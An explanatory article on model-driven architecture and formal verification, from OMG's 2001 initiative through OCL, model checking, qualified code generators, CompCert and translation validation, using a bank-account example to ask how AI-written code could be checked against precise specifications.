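# Model-driven architecture and the checking of AI-written software

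## Design models, code generators and AI that writes programs

Model-driven architecture is an approach to software development in which people describe a program in a precise model and tools turn that model into code. The Object Management Group (OMG), a not-for-profit consortium of software vendors, developers and users, launched it in 2001. Programmers had long drawn diagrams of their systems, but they usually wrote the code by hand afterwards, and the diagrams went out of date. In model-driven architecture, the model was to be the master copy. People would review and correct it, and a tool would regenerate the code whenever the model changed.

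Twenty-five years later, much new code comes from language models, which are neural networks trained on text and code, and people have trouble reading all of it. This gives the older arrangement a second use. If people can check a short, precise statement of what a program must do, and a machine can check that the code follows it, perhaps nobody needs to read every line.

### What OMG launched in 2001

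Large companies ran their programs on several kinds of middleware, the software that lets programs on different machines work together, and had to rewrite programs whenever a new kind appeared. OMG's members were trying to solve this problem, not to prove programs correct. *Model Driven Architecture* (Soley, 2000), an early white paper on the idea, begins: "It's about integration. It's about interoperability." OMG already had its own middleware standard, CORBA, but rival products had also taken hold, so the consortium shifted the focus of its standards from running programs to their designs. OMG (2001) announced on 8 March 2001 that its members' representatives had voted for the new direction the week before. According to OMG's *MDA Specifications*, a second vote that September made it the base architecture for the group's standards.

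Development starts with a platform-independent model, which describes what the application does for the business and leaves out the technology. A platform-specific model adds the details of one kind of middleware. Both are design models, meaning formal descriptions of a system's data and behaviour from which code is produced. According to Siegel (2001) in *Developing In OMG's Model-Driven Architecture*, a tool then generates "all or most" of the running application from the platform-specific model. In practice, programmers still wrote part of the code. Vendors claimed that their tools generated between 40% and 80% of an application's code, according to a trade report of July 2003 excerpted in The Cover Pages' *OMG Model Driven Architecture (MDA)*.

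OMG's *Model Driven Architecture* (2001), a technical draft from that February, defined a model as a formal specification of a system's function, structure or behaviour, where "formal" means that every construct in the language has a defined meaning. A drawing of boxes and arrows without such definitions did not count. In *MDA Guide Version 1.0.1*, Miller and Mukerji (2003) relaxed the definition and let the text of a model be in ordinary language. They also added a computation-independent model, which sets out the requirements in the vocabulary of the people who do the work, who need not know anything about software. The strict definition is the useful one for checking AI-written software, because a conventional tool cannot decide whether code satisfies a paragraph of English.

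The technical draft illustrates the strict kind with an operation that moves money from a checking account to a savings account. Its preconditions, which must hold before it runs, are that the checking account contains at least the amount to be moved and that both accounts belong to the same customer. Its postconditions, which the code must guarantee when it finishes, are that the checking balance has gone down by that amount and the savings balance has gone up by it. These conditions stay the same whichever middleware carries out the transfer.

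OMG expected model-driven architecture to improve software modestly. Siegel argued that people could criticise a design before anyone coded it, when changes cost least, and that business experts could judge a model free of technical detail better than they could judge a finished program. The March announcement listed "improved application quality" among the benefits, along with lower cost and easier movement between platforms, but it did not promise a proof that the generated code was correct. Model-driven architecture can therefore serve as a precedent for how to arrange the parts of a system for checking AI-written software, but the evidence for correctness has to come from elsewhere.

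### From what people want to what the machine does

A bank account, for example, can be open, frozen or closed, and a customer can withdraw money from it. The bank has one firm rule, that the account "must never be overdrawn". Four things come between that rule and a customer's withdrawal at a cash machine, and a different error can occur in each.

The first is the requirement, which is what people want the software to do. It is usually stated in ordinary language or not stated at all, and the errors in it are gaps or ambiguities. For example, the rule leaves unclear whether the bank can charge a fee to an account that holds nothing, or whether a card payment approved on Friday and due to settle on Monday counts against the balance over the weekend. It also doesn't define "frozen". Most people would guess that a frozen account blocks withdrawals, but fewer would agree on whether it blocks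 deposits.

The next step is the specification, which states in a formal language what a program must do, precisely enough for a machine to check. A design model can serve as the specification or contain it as preconditions and postconditions. A faithful specification accepts exactly the behaviour the requirement allows, but the requirement can be mistranslated. Somebody might write that the account refuses a withdrawal if the balance is already below zero, which permits the withdrawal that takes it there. A specification can also be weak, meaning that some wrong programs satisfy it. For example, if the only condition is that the balance never drops below zero, a program that refuses every withdrawal meets it.

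OMG's own transfer example has a gap of this kind, because the published fragment allows the amount to be negative. A transfer of minus $500 meets both preconditions, since any account in credit holds more than minus $500. Code that met the postconditions exactly would then take $500 out of the savings account, even if the account held only $100. One line of the fragment also gets the names of the two accounts wrong. A tool would reject the wrong names at once, but it could find the missing limit only if somebody had also written down that the savings account may not go below zero.

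Errors in the code are ordinary bugs, where the program does something its specification rules out. The last kind of error occurs in the running system, where correct code can still fail because the hardware, the compiler, a library or another program behaves in a way the code's author did not expect. For example, two cash machines might serve the same account, which holds $100, at the same instant. Each program reads the balance, finds that $80 is available and pays out $80. Either withdrawal would be correct alone, but together they leave the bank $60 short. The author had assumed that withdrawals happen one at a time. This is an environment assumption, a claim about hardware, libraries, users or other programs that the author takes for granted when reasoning about the code.

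It is easier to find where code departs from its specification than where a specification departs from the requirement. Code and specification are both formal texts, so a machine can compare them, but the requirement is somebody's intention. If the specification is wrong, every later check can still pass while the program does the wrong thing.

### Testing and proof

Testing a program means running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. Suppose a tester starts each test with $100 in the account. The tester withdraws $30 and sees $70 left, withdraws $100 and sees $0 left, and tries to withdraw $150 and is refused. The code would pass all three tests even if it dropped the cents when comparing the amount with the balance. A request for $100.50 would then go through, because 100 is no more than 100, and the account would be overdrawn by 50 cents. A careful tester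 might have tried that amount. But if the program stores the balance and the amount as 64-bit whole numbers, there are about 3 × 10³⁸ combinations, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need about 10²² years to try them all.

A proof replaces a list of cases with one argument that covers them all. If a withdrawal from a bank account is no larger than the balance, it cannot leave the balance below zero, whatever the two numbers are. Proving that no sequence of operations can ever overdraw the account also requires showing that the balance starts at zero or above, and that every operation that starts with such a balance leaves it at zero or above. These operations include the monthly fee and a clerk's correction of an earlier mistake, and the proof fails if it omits any of them.

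People can write such arguments by hand, but for software they normally rely on a verifier, a program that checks whether the code has been proved to meet its specification. A sound verifier would reject any proof offered for the version that drops the cents, because no valid one exists. Relying on a verifier's result also means relying on the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the proof to guarantee that the running software meets its specification: the verifier itself, the compiler and the description of the hardware.

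Proof is stronger than testing for checking that code meets its specification, but testing is still useful. A test runs the real program on a real machine, so it can expose a false assumption about the environment on which the proof relied. People also often discover that a specification is wrong when a test produces a result they did not want.

### Fixed rules and changing output

A code generator is a conventional program that turns a design model into code by fixed rules, so the same model produces the same code each time. Miller and Mukerji described this as "just another level of compilation", like the compilers that have translated programming languages into machine instructions since the 1950s. They recalled that the first users of FORTRAN met colleagues who were sure they could write better machine code by hand.

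People now draw the same comparison for AI. An undated essay from the publisher O'Reilly notes that for decades only a few specialists have needed to inspect compiler output, and concludes that developers should focus on writing specifications and verifying behaviour against them. That conclusion may well be right, but the comparison has limits. People stopped reading compiler output because a compiler applies the same rules every time. Its makers can examine those rules, and thousands of users exercise them. A faulty rule produces the same mistake everywhere, but somebody only has to find and fix it once to correct every program compiled afterwards.

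Unlike a code generator, a language model calculates how probable each possible next fragment of text is and normally picks among them partly at random. The same request for a withdrawal function can therefore produce a correct program one time and one that drops the cents the next. An engineer can turn off the randomness, which makes the output mostly repeatable, but this does not provide a set of rules to inspect. Changing one word in the request may still change the code unexpectedly. A thousand good programs are some evidence that the next one will be good, but they do not guarantee it, so each program has to be checked.

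### How much code, and who reads it

AI now writes a great deal of code that needs checking. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, an October 2026 article about Anthropic's filing to go public, reported that the company's language model, Claude, writes 90% of its own code. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, quoted in Inshorts' *75% of Google's new code is AI-generated*, said earlier that year that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn. Both companies sell AI and are hardly typical. Pichai added that engineers approve the code, which raises the question of how closely they can read it.

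*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Of those who answered, 82% said that developers still review most or all AI-generated code by hand before it joins the main program. Only 26% were very confident that they understood it as thoroughly as code written by a person. Another 58% said they grasp the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Two thirds reported that the changes submitted for review had grown larger, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. At 47% of respondents' organisations, AI agents review code that the same agents wrote.

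A company that sells AI code review paid for that survey. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) describes another from the same autumn, commissioned by a company that sells tools for tracing faults, which placed the bottleneck in debugging, comprehension and maintenance. Each survey found the main difficulty in an area close to its sponsor's product, so the exact percentages deserve some suspicion. Both found that understanding code now takes longer than writing it.

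People would check the specification instead of the code, and a machine would prove that the AI-written code follows it. For the bank account, people would read a page of conditions on withdrawals, fees and frozen accounts, and the machine would check thousands of lines of code against them. Which risks of AI-written code would these two checks limit, and by how much? Finding out how much requires measuring how often AI-written programs of a realistic size can pass the machine's check, and how often code that passes still does something people did not want, because the specification was weak or the computer running the code did not behave as the proof assumed.

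## From a checked design model to code

A model-driven tool chain turns a design model into a program in several steps, and the bank account example is small enough to follow through all of them. Suppose the balance is a whole number of cents that starts at zero, and the monthly fee is $5. The bank has also settled one of the questions its rule left open by deciding that a frozen account allows no deposits or withdrawals but is still charged the fee.

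### Writing the design model

Most people who draw design models use OMG's Unified Modeling Language (UML), a family of diagram types. A modeling language's metamodel defines which models are legal by specifying the kinds of element they may contain and how those elements may connect. For example, UML's metamodel lets a class own attributes and operations, and requires a transition between two states to have exactly one source and one target. An editor that applies the metamodel will reject a transition with no target, but it will accept a model of a bank account that lets anyone overdraw, because the metamodel has no rules about overdrafts.

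The bank's rule has to go into the design model as a constraint. OMG's language for this is the Object Constraint Language (OCL), which OMG's *Object Constraint Language Specification* (2000) defines as a formal language whose expressions cannot change the system they describe. For the account, the designer writes:

```
context Account
inv:  balance >= 0

context Account::withdraw(amount : Integer)
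pre:  amount > 0 and amount <= balance
post: balance = balance@pre - amount
```

The line that begins with "inv" is an invariant, a condition that every account must always meet. In the postcondition, "balance@pre" means the balance before the withdrawal. The amount must be positive, which rules out negative amounts like the minus $500 that OMG's transfer example allowed.

Here, "always" means before and after each call to an operation, according to *Assertions, Constraints, OCL and Contracting*, a set of teaching slides from the Eclipse ECESIS Project that also uses a bank account as an example. An invariant may fail while the call is running, which is harmless as long as nothing else reads the account in the meantime.

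OCL describes single operations well, but the designer also needs to show which events an account accepts at each stage of its life. A state machine shows this with states and transitions. An event triggers each transition. A transition may also have an effect, a guard, or both, where a guard is a condition that must be true for the transition to happen.

| State | Event | Guard | Effect | Next state |
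|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | deposit(amount) | amount > 0 | add amount to balance | Open |
| Open | withdraw(amount) | amount > 0 and amount ≤ balance | subtract amount from balance | Open |
| Open | chargeFee | balance ≥ 500 | subtract 500 from balance | Open |
| Open | freeze | none | none | Frozen |
| Open | close | balance = 0 | none | Closed |
| Frozen | chargeFee | none | subtract 500 from balance | Frozen |
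| Frozen | unfreeze | none | none | Open |

This table contains a mistake that is easy to read past.

### Searching for a forbidden path

A model checker is a program that explores every situation a design can reach and looks for one that breaks a given property. For the account, a situation is a state together with a balance. The balance can take infinitely many values, so somebody has to limit them first. Suppose all deposits and withdrawals are $5 or $10 and no balance may exceed $20.

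The search starts with an open account that holds $0. The guards block a withdrawal or a fee, so one event can lead to only four new situations: open with $5, open with $10, frozen with $0 and closed with $0. The model checker then tries every event from each of these. No guard blocks the fee on the frozen account, so charging it makes the balance minus $5. This violates the invariant, and the model checker prints the events that led to it, freeze and then chargeFee. The designer had put a guard on the fee for open accounts but forgotten it for frozen ones.

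Once the designer adds the missing guard, the account can reach only 11 situations: five balances while open, the same five while frozen, and closed with $0. None of them breaks the invariant. The search covers only those amounts, but a verifier can extend the result to all amounts by proving that no row of the table can take the balance below zero. Neither check can determine whether the bank wants to waive the fee for a customer whose frozen account holds $3.

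*Formalizing UML State Machines for Automated Verification* (André, Liu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed work from 1997 to 2021 and found that nearly all tools for checking UML state machines translate them into the language of an existing model checker, such as Spin. Almost nobody had proved such a translation correct, so a check that finds no errors may apply to a model that differs slightly from the diagram. When a check found a forbidden path, most tools also had trouble showing it on the original diagram, where a designer needs to see it. Seven of the eleven tools compared were no longer available. One developer lost the code after her university deleted her data and her backups went missing.

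### Rewriting the design and printing the code

A model-to-model transformation often comes between the design model and the code. It turns a design model that follows one metamodel into a model that follows another. *Tractable Verification of Model Transformations* (Lúcio, 2026) uses the example of turning UML class diagrams into Java syntax trees. A syntax tree represents a program's classes, fields and methods as a structure that software can process before generating the code as text.

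The example has 22 rules in six layers. Each rule specifies a pattern to look for and the elements to create when the pattern matches. For the account, one rule would find the class Account in its package and create a public Java class with the same name. Rules in the next layer would create a field for the balance and a method for each operation, and later rules would add a getter method to read the field and a setter method to change it.

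Lúcio checks such transformations against stated properties, such as "every attribute that a class owns becomes a field in the corresponding Java class". Most transformation languages are as powerful as general programming languages, so no procedure can decide every such question about them. Lúcio's language, DSLTrans, is deliberately weaker because its rules can add elements but never change or delete them. For a precisely defined part of the language and certain kinds of property, Lúcio proved that any transformation that breaks a property does so on some input below a size that can be calculated in advance, so a finite search is enough. Across 29 transformations with 899 properties, Lúcio's tool proved 552 properties, found counterexamples to 345 and ran out of time on two. Some of the counterexamples were intentional tests.

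Properties like these establish that the right elements exist, but not that the code behaves correctly. For example, a transformation could satisfy all of them and still generate a setter that lets any other part of the program change an account's balance to minus $5.

A template then prints the code. It is ordinary program text with gaps, and a tool fills the gaps from the design model. A simple template for the account's events might look like this, with the gaps in angle marks:

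```
boolean «event.name»(«event.parameters») {
  «FOR t IN event.transitions»
    if (state == «t.source» && «t.guard») {
        «t.effect»
        state = «t.target»;
        return true;
    }
  «ENDFOR»
    return false;
}
```

For a withdrawal, the tool prints this Java method:

```
boolean withdraw(int amount) {
    if (state == OPEN && amount > 0 && amount <= balance) {
        balance = balance - amount;
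        state = OPEN;
        return true;
    }
    return false;
}
```

The fee appears in two rows of the table, so its method gets two "if" blocks. The output looks like code a person would write, and a reviewer can match each line to a row. But the template also sets details that the table doesn't specify. It uses Java's "int" for the balance, and if two guards are true at once, the code takes whichever transition the tool printed first.

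### What the generator has to preserve

The model checker examined the design model, but customers will use the code. A result about the design model carries over only if the code generator meets one condition. For every design model m and every property P of the kind checked, if m satisfies P, then the generated code G(m) satisfies P:

m ⊨ P ⇒ G(m) ⊨ P

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". The condition covers every legal design model because people will keep changing their models and will want to rely on the generator each time. It covers only the kind of property somebody checked. Searching the account's states, for instance, doesn't show how long a withdrawal takes. The properties must also include what the program has to do, such as pay out a valid withdrawal. Otherwise, a generator that always printed an empty program would meet the condition.

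The account's template already breaks the condition. OCL's integers have no upper limit, but a Java "int" has 32 bits and stops at 2,147,483,647, which is $21,474,836.47 when balances are stored in cents. Suppose an account holds $21,474,836.00 and its owner deposits $1. In the design model, the balance goes up by a dollar. In Java, the sum exceeds the limit and wraps around to the negative end of the range, leaving the account $21,474,835.96 overdrawn. The generated code therefore breaks the bank's only firm rule, even though the model checker was right about the design.

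One repair is to add a guard to the design model requiring that the balance plus the deposit amount not exceed 2,147,483,647. If the template copies that guard into Java word for word, the guard fails in the same way, because the sum wraps around before Java compares it with the limit and so is always within it. The template has to subtract the balance from the limit and compare the amount with the difference, or use a number type that cannot overflow.

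Timing can break the condition too. A UML state machine finishes one event before it starts the next, but calls to the generated Java method can overlap. Two cash machines using the account at the same time could therefore overdraw it unless the template also generates a lock.

Researchers have treated the condition in very different ways. *Formalizing Cyber–Physical System Model Transformation via Abstract Interpretation* (2019) makes it part of the definition, so a mapping counts as a transformation only if it turns correct models into correct models. *MontiArc* (2014) describes a language for designing distributed systems. Its transformations are written in Java and are "assumed to be semantics preserving". The paper adds that a general proof would require a formal definition of the transformations. *Formal Model-Driven Engineering* (2013) comes closer to what a proof needs, because it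 gives a mathematical meaning to both its design notation and the part of the programming language that its generator uses.

*Verified System Development with the AutoFocus Tool Chain* (2012) describes two common practices that make the condition impossible to check. Some generators produce only the structure of a program and ignore its behaviour. With others, the design model means whatever the generated code does, so the generator can never be wrong and a model checker has nothing independent to examine. AutoFocus's developers fixed the meaning of their design language before they wrote any generators, which is necessary if people are going to rely on the design. Showing that a real generator meets the condition then takes proof, testing or a check on each program it produces.

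### What UML leaves open

For ordinary UML, whether m satisfies P often has no single answer. OMG wrote the rules in English, and André and colleagues call them "semi-formal" at most. Some of the gaps are accidents of wording, but OMG left others deliberately so that UML would suit many kinds of system. Taleghani and Atlee (2006) point out in *Semantic Variations among UML StateMachines* that users can build a variant that fits their needs and still complies with the standard.

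One of the deliberate gaps is the order in which a state machine handles events that arrive while it is busy. These events wait in a pool, and OMG's UML 2.5 specification does not define which comes out first. Suppose a deposit of $100 and then a withdrawal of $80 arrive at an empty account, and both have to wait. If the account handles them in order of arrival, the customer gets the money. If it handles the withdrawal first, the guard is false and UML requires the account to discard the event. Neither order overdraws the account, and both follow the standard, but the property "a withdrawal covered by an earlier deposit succeeds" holds only for the first order.

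UML also leaves some choices between transitions open. Suppose the bank adds a transition that freezes an account after any withdrawal of more than $1,000, and nobody changes the guard on ordinary withdrawals. When a customer with $3,000 takes out $2,000, both guards are true. UML allows only one transition to happen but does not specify which. The generated code takes the first one in the list, so the order in which somebody drew the arrows could determine whether large withdrawals freeze an account.

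Taleghani and Atlee compared three commercial tools and found that the same diagram could behave differently in each. In Rhapsody, one event could set off a chain of transitions, even an endless one, while BridgePoint stopped after a single transition. BridgePoint had no guards, so the account's table could not have run in it without changes. All three tools handled events in order of arrival, so designers may have relied on that order without knowing that the standard did not require it.

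A model checker can explore every behaviour that UML allows. If the property holds for all of them, it does not matter which one the generated code follows. However, this approach produces false alarms about paths that the real program would never take. The alternative is to choose one interpretation and make both the model checker and the code generator follow it. André and colleagues describe a tool built roughly this way, HUGO/RT, which translates a state machine into a common intermediate language, then generates both Java code and the input for Spin from the result. A mistake in the shared step would affect both outputs, so comparing them would not reveal it.

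Even finding all the gaps takes work. In *Need an explicit listing of all semantic variation points*, Selic (2008) asked OMG to list the deliberate ones in one appendix. OMG's issue list still showed the request as open in 2015.

### Foundational UML

Executable UML is a general name for versions of UML with rules precise enough for a tool to run a design model directly. Several companies and research groups had their own versions. Mayerhofer (2011), in *Breathing new life into models*, explains that their tools interpreted UML's English text differently and so could not work together. In February 2011 OMG released a common standard, Foundational UML (fUML).

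The standard covers only part of UML, mainly classes and the actions and activities that describe what a program does step by step. For that part, it supplies an execution model, which specifies precisely how a tool must run any legal design. The execution model is itself written in a small portion of UML. To avoid circularity, OMG's *Semantics of a Foundational Subset for Executable UML Models (fUML)* (2018) defines that portion separately, using axioms in formal logic that distinguish legal sequences of steps from illegal ones. For the part of UML that the standard covers, "the design model satisfies P" therefore means precisely that P holds for every legal sequence.

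OMG's *Precise Semantics of UML State Machines* (2019) later extended the approach to state machines and included a set of tests. An account like the one above would need both standards.

Foundational UML still explicitly leaves time, the scheduling of parallel activities and the reliability of messages up to the tool. By default, waiting events leave the pool in the order they entered it, and a tool that uses a different order must document its rule precisely. This default doesn't guarantee that the customer's $100 deposit is handled before the withdrawal. Events need not arrive in the order they were sent, even if they come from the same source, according to an entry in the issue list for OMG's *Precise Semantics of UML State Machines*. The withdrawal could therefore enter the pool first, and a tool that follows every rule would then discard it. A designer who needs the two in order has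 to build that into the design, for example by numbering the messages.

A precise standard also doesn't guarantee that the tools are correct. OMG calls a formal proof the ideal way to show that a tool follows the standard, but expects people to rely on tests and manual checks of the results in practice.

### The code people write by hand

Templates are good at repetitive code, such as classes, fields, database access and the skeleton of a state machine. They cannot print business logic that isn't in the design model. If the account's design includes an operation called calculateInterest but doesn't describe the calculation, the template prints an empty method, and a programmer fills in the rules for rates, leap years and rounding.

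The preservation condition covers G(m), but the program that runs is G(m) plus the handwritten code. If the handwritten interest method, which the model checker did not check, corrects an earlier overpayment by subtracting it directly from the balance, it can overdraw the account without passing through any guard. One remedy is to give the method a precondition and postcondition in the design model and have a verifier check the handwritten body against them. Another is to make the balance private to the generated code, so that handwritten code can change it only through deposits, withdrawals and fees.

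Programmers can also edit the generated code. Suppose a branch wants to allow its customers a $20 overdraft, and a programmer changes one line of the withdrawal method to permit it. The design model still has the old guard, so the model checker keeps reporting that no account can be overdrawn, which is no longer true of the program. The next time someone regenerates the code, the overdraft is removed without warning. Some tools prevent this by preserving marked sections of handwritten code, but this also preserves the mismatch between the model and the program.

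The 2014 paper *Software and System Modeling Based on a Unified Formal Semantics* proposes a way to make changes without losing earlier results. Developers choose from a set of changes that experts have already proved safe for certain properties. If they make any other change, they have to establish the properties again. The overdraft would not be in the set, because its purpose is to permit what the invariant forbids.

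*Semantic Properties for Lightweight Specification in Knowledgeable Development Environments* suggests another approach, which is to link the two texts so that a change in either one automatically updates the other. In the overdraft example, the new guard would have appeared in the design model, and the next run of the model checker would have found a short path to a negative balance. Somebody would then have had to choose between the bank's rule and the branch's request. But the link works only for code that has a counterpart in the design, and the interest calculation has none.

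The strictest arrangement is to forbid edits to generated code and keep handwritten code in separate files. Every change to a guard or a transition then starts in the design model and goes through the model checker again. Even an urgent repair has to take this route, although changing one line of Java would be much quicker.

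## How a code generator earns trust

The bank's template turned a correct design into a program that could overdraw an account, and the code it produced looked ordinary. People who build software for aircraft, reactors and trains guard against such errors in three ways. They develop the generator to the same standard as the software it produces, prove it correct for every input, or check every program it produces. If a language model replaces the generator, only the third method still works.

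### Qualifying the tool

Software for airliners usually follows a standard called DO-178C. US regulators accept it as one way, though not the only way, to meet their safety rules, according to the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). Safety engineers give each piece of software a level from A to E, depending on how much harm a failure could cause, and level A software has to pass the most checks.

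A companion standard, DO-330, covers software tools. If a team fully verifies what a tool produces, the tool needs no approval, as Pothon explains in *Dissimilar tools*. To skip those checks, the team has to qualify the tool by showing that it is at least as dependable as the work it replaces. A code generator can put an error into the aircraft's software, so it needs the strictest of five qualification levels, TQL-1, when used for level A software, and TQL-2 when used for level B. A tool that only checks code cannot add an error, though it may miss one, so it needs only TQL-4 or TQL-5.

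According to *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013), qualifying a code generator takes about as much effort as developing the aircraft software itself. The developer writes down every rule for translating a design into code. Reviewers check that each rule is right, and testers check that the tool follows it. This process is meant to ensure that everything in the design is also in the code, but it doesn't check whether the design itself is right.

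SCADE Suite, a design tool from Ansys, is a well-known example. Engineers draw data flows and state machines, and SCADE's generator, KCG, turns them into C or Ada. Unlike UML, SCADE's language has a rigorous definition, so a design has only one meaning. The generated code is deliberately plain, with no recursion, a fixed limit on every loop, and all memory reserved in advance, as Ansys' *Efficient Development of Safe Avionics Software with DO-178C Objectives Using SCADE Suite* (2025) explains.

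KCG has a TQL-1 qualification. DO-178C would normally require a team to check six things about the source code, and Ansys' *Efficient Verification of Safe Avionics Software with DO-178C Objectives Using SCADE Suite* lists what is left of each:

| Does the source code... | What the team still has to do |
|---|---|
| agree with the detailed design? | Review connections to code from outside SCADE |
| agree with the software architecture? | Nothing |
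| allow verification? | Nothing |
| follow the coding standard? | Confirm that the design stays within the limits of Ansys' compiler tests |
| trace back to the detailed design? | Nothing |
| have accurate and consistent content? | Analyse running time, arithmetic overflow and similar problems |

Pothon adds that the team must confirm that it ran the generator on every design file. Even with a qualified generator, the bank would still have had to check for arithmetic overflow, the fault that let its template overdraw an account. The team still reviews the design against the written requirements and tests the finished program on the aircraft's hardware. Nobody may edit the generated code, according to Ansys' *Efficient Verification of Safe Space Software with ECSS-E-ST-40C and ECSS-Q-ST-80C*, which covers the European rules for spacecraft.

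Ansys, which sells SCADE, claims that it halves the cost of level A software. Some companies qualify their own generators. Aviation Today's *Thales Develops, Verifies Autocode Generator Using AdaCore Tool* (2017) reports that Thales did so at TQL-2, for level B software.

### Proving the generator correct

Unlike reviews and tests, a proof can cover every design that a generator might receive. The best-known example is CompCert, a compiler that turns programs in the language C into assembly code, a readable form of machine instructions. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, states what its developers proved. For every source program S, compiled program C and behaviour B that does not involve "going wrong":

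Comp(S) = OK(C) and S ⇓ B ⇒ C ⇓ B

"Comp(S) = OK(C)" means that the compiler accepted S and produced C. "S ⇓ B" means that running S produces the behaviour B, which includes whether the program finishes and all its inputs and outputs. The theorem guarantees that the compiled program does what the source program does. It gives no guarantee for a program that goes wrong, such as by reading past the end of an array. It also doesn't guarantee that the compiler will accept a program, so a compiler that rejected everything would satisfy it.

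The theorem implies the preservation condition for every specification of a program's visible behaviour. If somebody has proved that S meets such a specification, C meets it too, with no further proof needed about the compiler. The compiler also preserves a program's faults. CompCert's developers defined what happens when a sum exceeds 32 bits, so a version of the bank's deposit method in the C language would compile into code that overdraws the account in the same way.

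In the version Leroy describes, compilation takes 14 passes, each making a small change. For each pass, the developers proved that every step of the original program corresponds to steps of the translated program with the same inputs and outputs. Together, these proofs cover the whole translation from C to assembly code. A program called Coq, since renamed Rocq, checked every line of the proofs. The work took about three person-years and 42,000 lines, of which 76% were the correctness proof and only 14% defined the compiler's algorithms. The compiled programs ran about 12% slower than those from GCC, a standard C compiler, at its second optimisation level.

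### Random programs

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) tested CompCert alongside ten ordinary compilers. The researchers' tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that end by printing a checksum of their variables. Nobody knows in advance what the checksum should be, so the researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran each version and compared the checksums. If one compiler's version printed a different checksum from the others, that compiler probably had a bug.

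The comparison works only if each program has a single correct result. The C standard lists 191 kinds of operation with undefined results and 52 kinds of choice left to the compiler. Csmith keeps its programs from depending on any of them by analysing each piece of code before adding it and by inserting run-time safety checks.

Over three years the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, the two main open-source compilers. GCC's developers ranked 25 of the GCC bugs as serious enough to hold up a release. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. Four of the GCC bugs and 19 of the LLVM bugs appeared even with optimisation turned off, a traditional precaution.

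CompCert had bugs too, but in different places. Six were in the unproved front end, which prepares C code for the proved passes. One made the compiler treat the comparison −1 ≤ 1 as false in certain expressions. Another two came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor. One instruction has room for a 16-bit number, and CompCert gave it −44,432, which doesn't fit. The description omitted this limit, so a valid proof still allowed code that the real processor couldn't run. The assembler, the next tool in the chain, rejected the code.

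Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's proved optimisation passes, though they found bugs in the optimisation passes of every other compiler they tested. The search took about six years of processor time. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler they had tested for which Csmith could not find wrong-code errors. At the time, Csmith generated no floating-point arithmetic, strings or recursion, so the result is weaker evidence about those. Still, the pattern is hard to explain except by the proof. Other researchers later tested Simulink, a design tool that also generates C, with random block diagrams and found bugs.

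### From compilers to design models

CompCert starts from C, which is much less abstract than a design model. Vélus, another proved compiler, starts from a more abstract language. It translates programs in Lustre, a research language on which SCADE's language builds, into the form of C that CompCert's proved passes accept. Together, the two proofs cover the translation from a data-flow design to assembly code. However, *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) reports that Vélus does not yet come with the tools that nuclear engineers would need to compile graphical diagrams.

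Fiat Cryptography applies proof to a narrower job, generating the fast arithmetic that encryption software needs for a given large prime number. Its input is little more than the prime and a few details of the processor. Its developers proved in Coq that the generated arithmetic gives the right answers, and Google's Chrome browser uses some of it. A generator this narrow can produce complicated code safely because its developers have few kinds of input to reason about.

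The engineers who built the safety software for Paris's driverless metro line 14, which opened in 1998, used the B method. They began with an abstract description of what the software must do and added detail in stages, proving at each stage that the more detailed version still satisfied the one before. A translator then turned the last version into ordinary code. The proofs don't cover the translator, and because they apply to one particular program, the next project needs new ones.

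### Checking each program

Even CompCert contains parts that nobody proved correct directly. One of them decides which values go into the processor's registers, its small number of very fast storage slots. Two values can share a register unless the program needs both at the same time. The code that finds a good arrangement is complicated and difficult to prove correct, but a checker only has to confirm that no two values needed at the same time share a register. Leroy therefore left the complicated code unproved and proved a small checker instead. If the checker finds two such values in the same register, compilation stops.

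In 1998 Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed treating a whole compiler this way, which they called translation validation. The compiler produces a program C from a source S as usual. A separate validator then compares the two and returns "true" only if it can establish that C preserves the meaning of S, written S ≈ C. Somebody can prove the validator correct by showing that, for every S and C:

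Validate(S, C) = true ⇒ S ≈ C

A compiler whose output always has to pass such a validator is as trustworthy as a proved compiler, even if the compiler itself is full of bugs. However, some correct programs will be rejected. No validator can decide for every pair of source and output whether the two match, so a sound one has to reject any pair it cannot settle.

Berard and Kreckel describe a current example from Framatome, which makes safety systems for nuclear reactors. Engineers draw a diagram by connecting blocks, such as adders and switches, from a library of more than 100 types. A generator that hasn't been proved correct turns the diagram into C, and a separate verifier reads both. The verifier lists every block in the code and confirms that the diagram contains exactly the same ones. It checks input devices and network messages in the same way. It then confirms that each connection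 runs between the right blocks and carries the right type of signal, and that the code runs each block after the blocks that feed it. Blocks that don't depend on each other can run in any order. CompCert compiles the C code only if all these checks succeed.

Berard and Kreckel argue that these checks are enough to show that the code means the same as the diagram. The argument is informal but convincing, because the generated code consists mostly of calls to ready-made blocks and the connections between them. Framatome also requires that the verifier share no source code with the generator, because a bug in shared code could both cause an error and hide it.

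### Code that arrives with a proof

A validator needs a complete source program or design to compare with the code. Proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in 1997, needs only a specification. Whoever produces the code also supplies a proof that it meets the specification, and the recipient runs a small program to check the proof. For the bank's withdrawal method, it could work like this:

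1. The bank publishes its specification: a withdrawal that starts with a balance of zero or more must leave a balance of zero or more.
2. The producer sends the method and a proof.
3. The checker reads the method and calculates the statement that has to be true for the method to meet the specification.
4. The checker goes through the proof and confirms that each line follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of logical rules, and that the last line is the statement it calculated.
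5. The bank runs the method only if both checks succeed.

If the method's guard is false, the balance doesn't change, so the interesting case is the one where money leaves the account. Writing b for the balance and a for the amount, the checker calculates this statement about 32-bit numbers:

b ≥ 0 and a > 0 and a ≤ b ⇒ b ⊖ a ≥ 0

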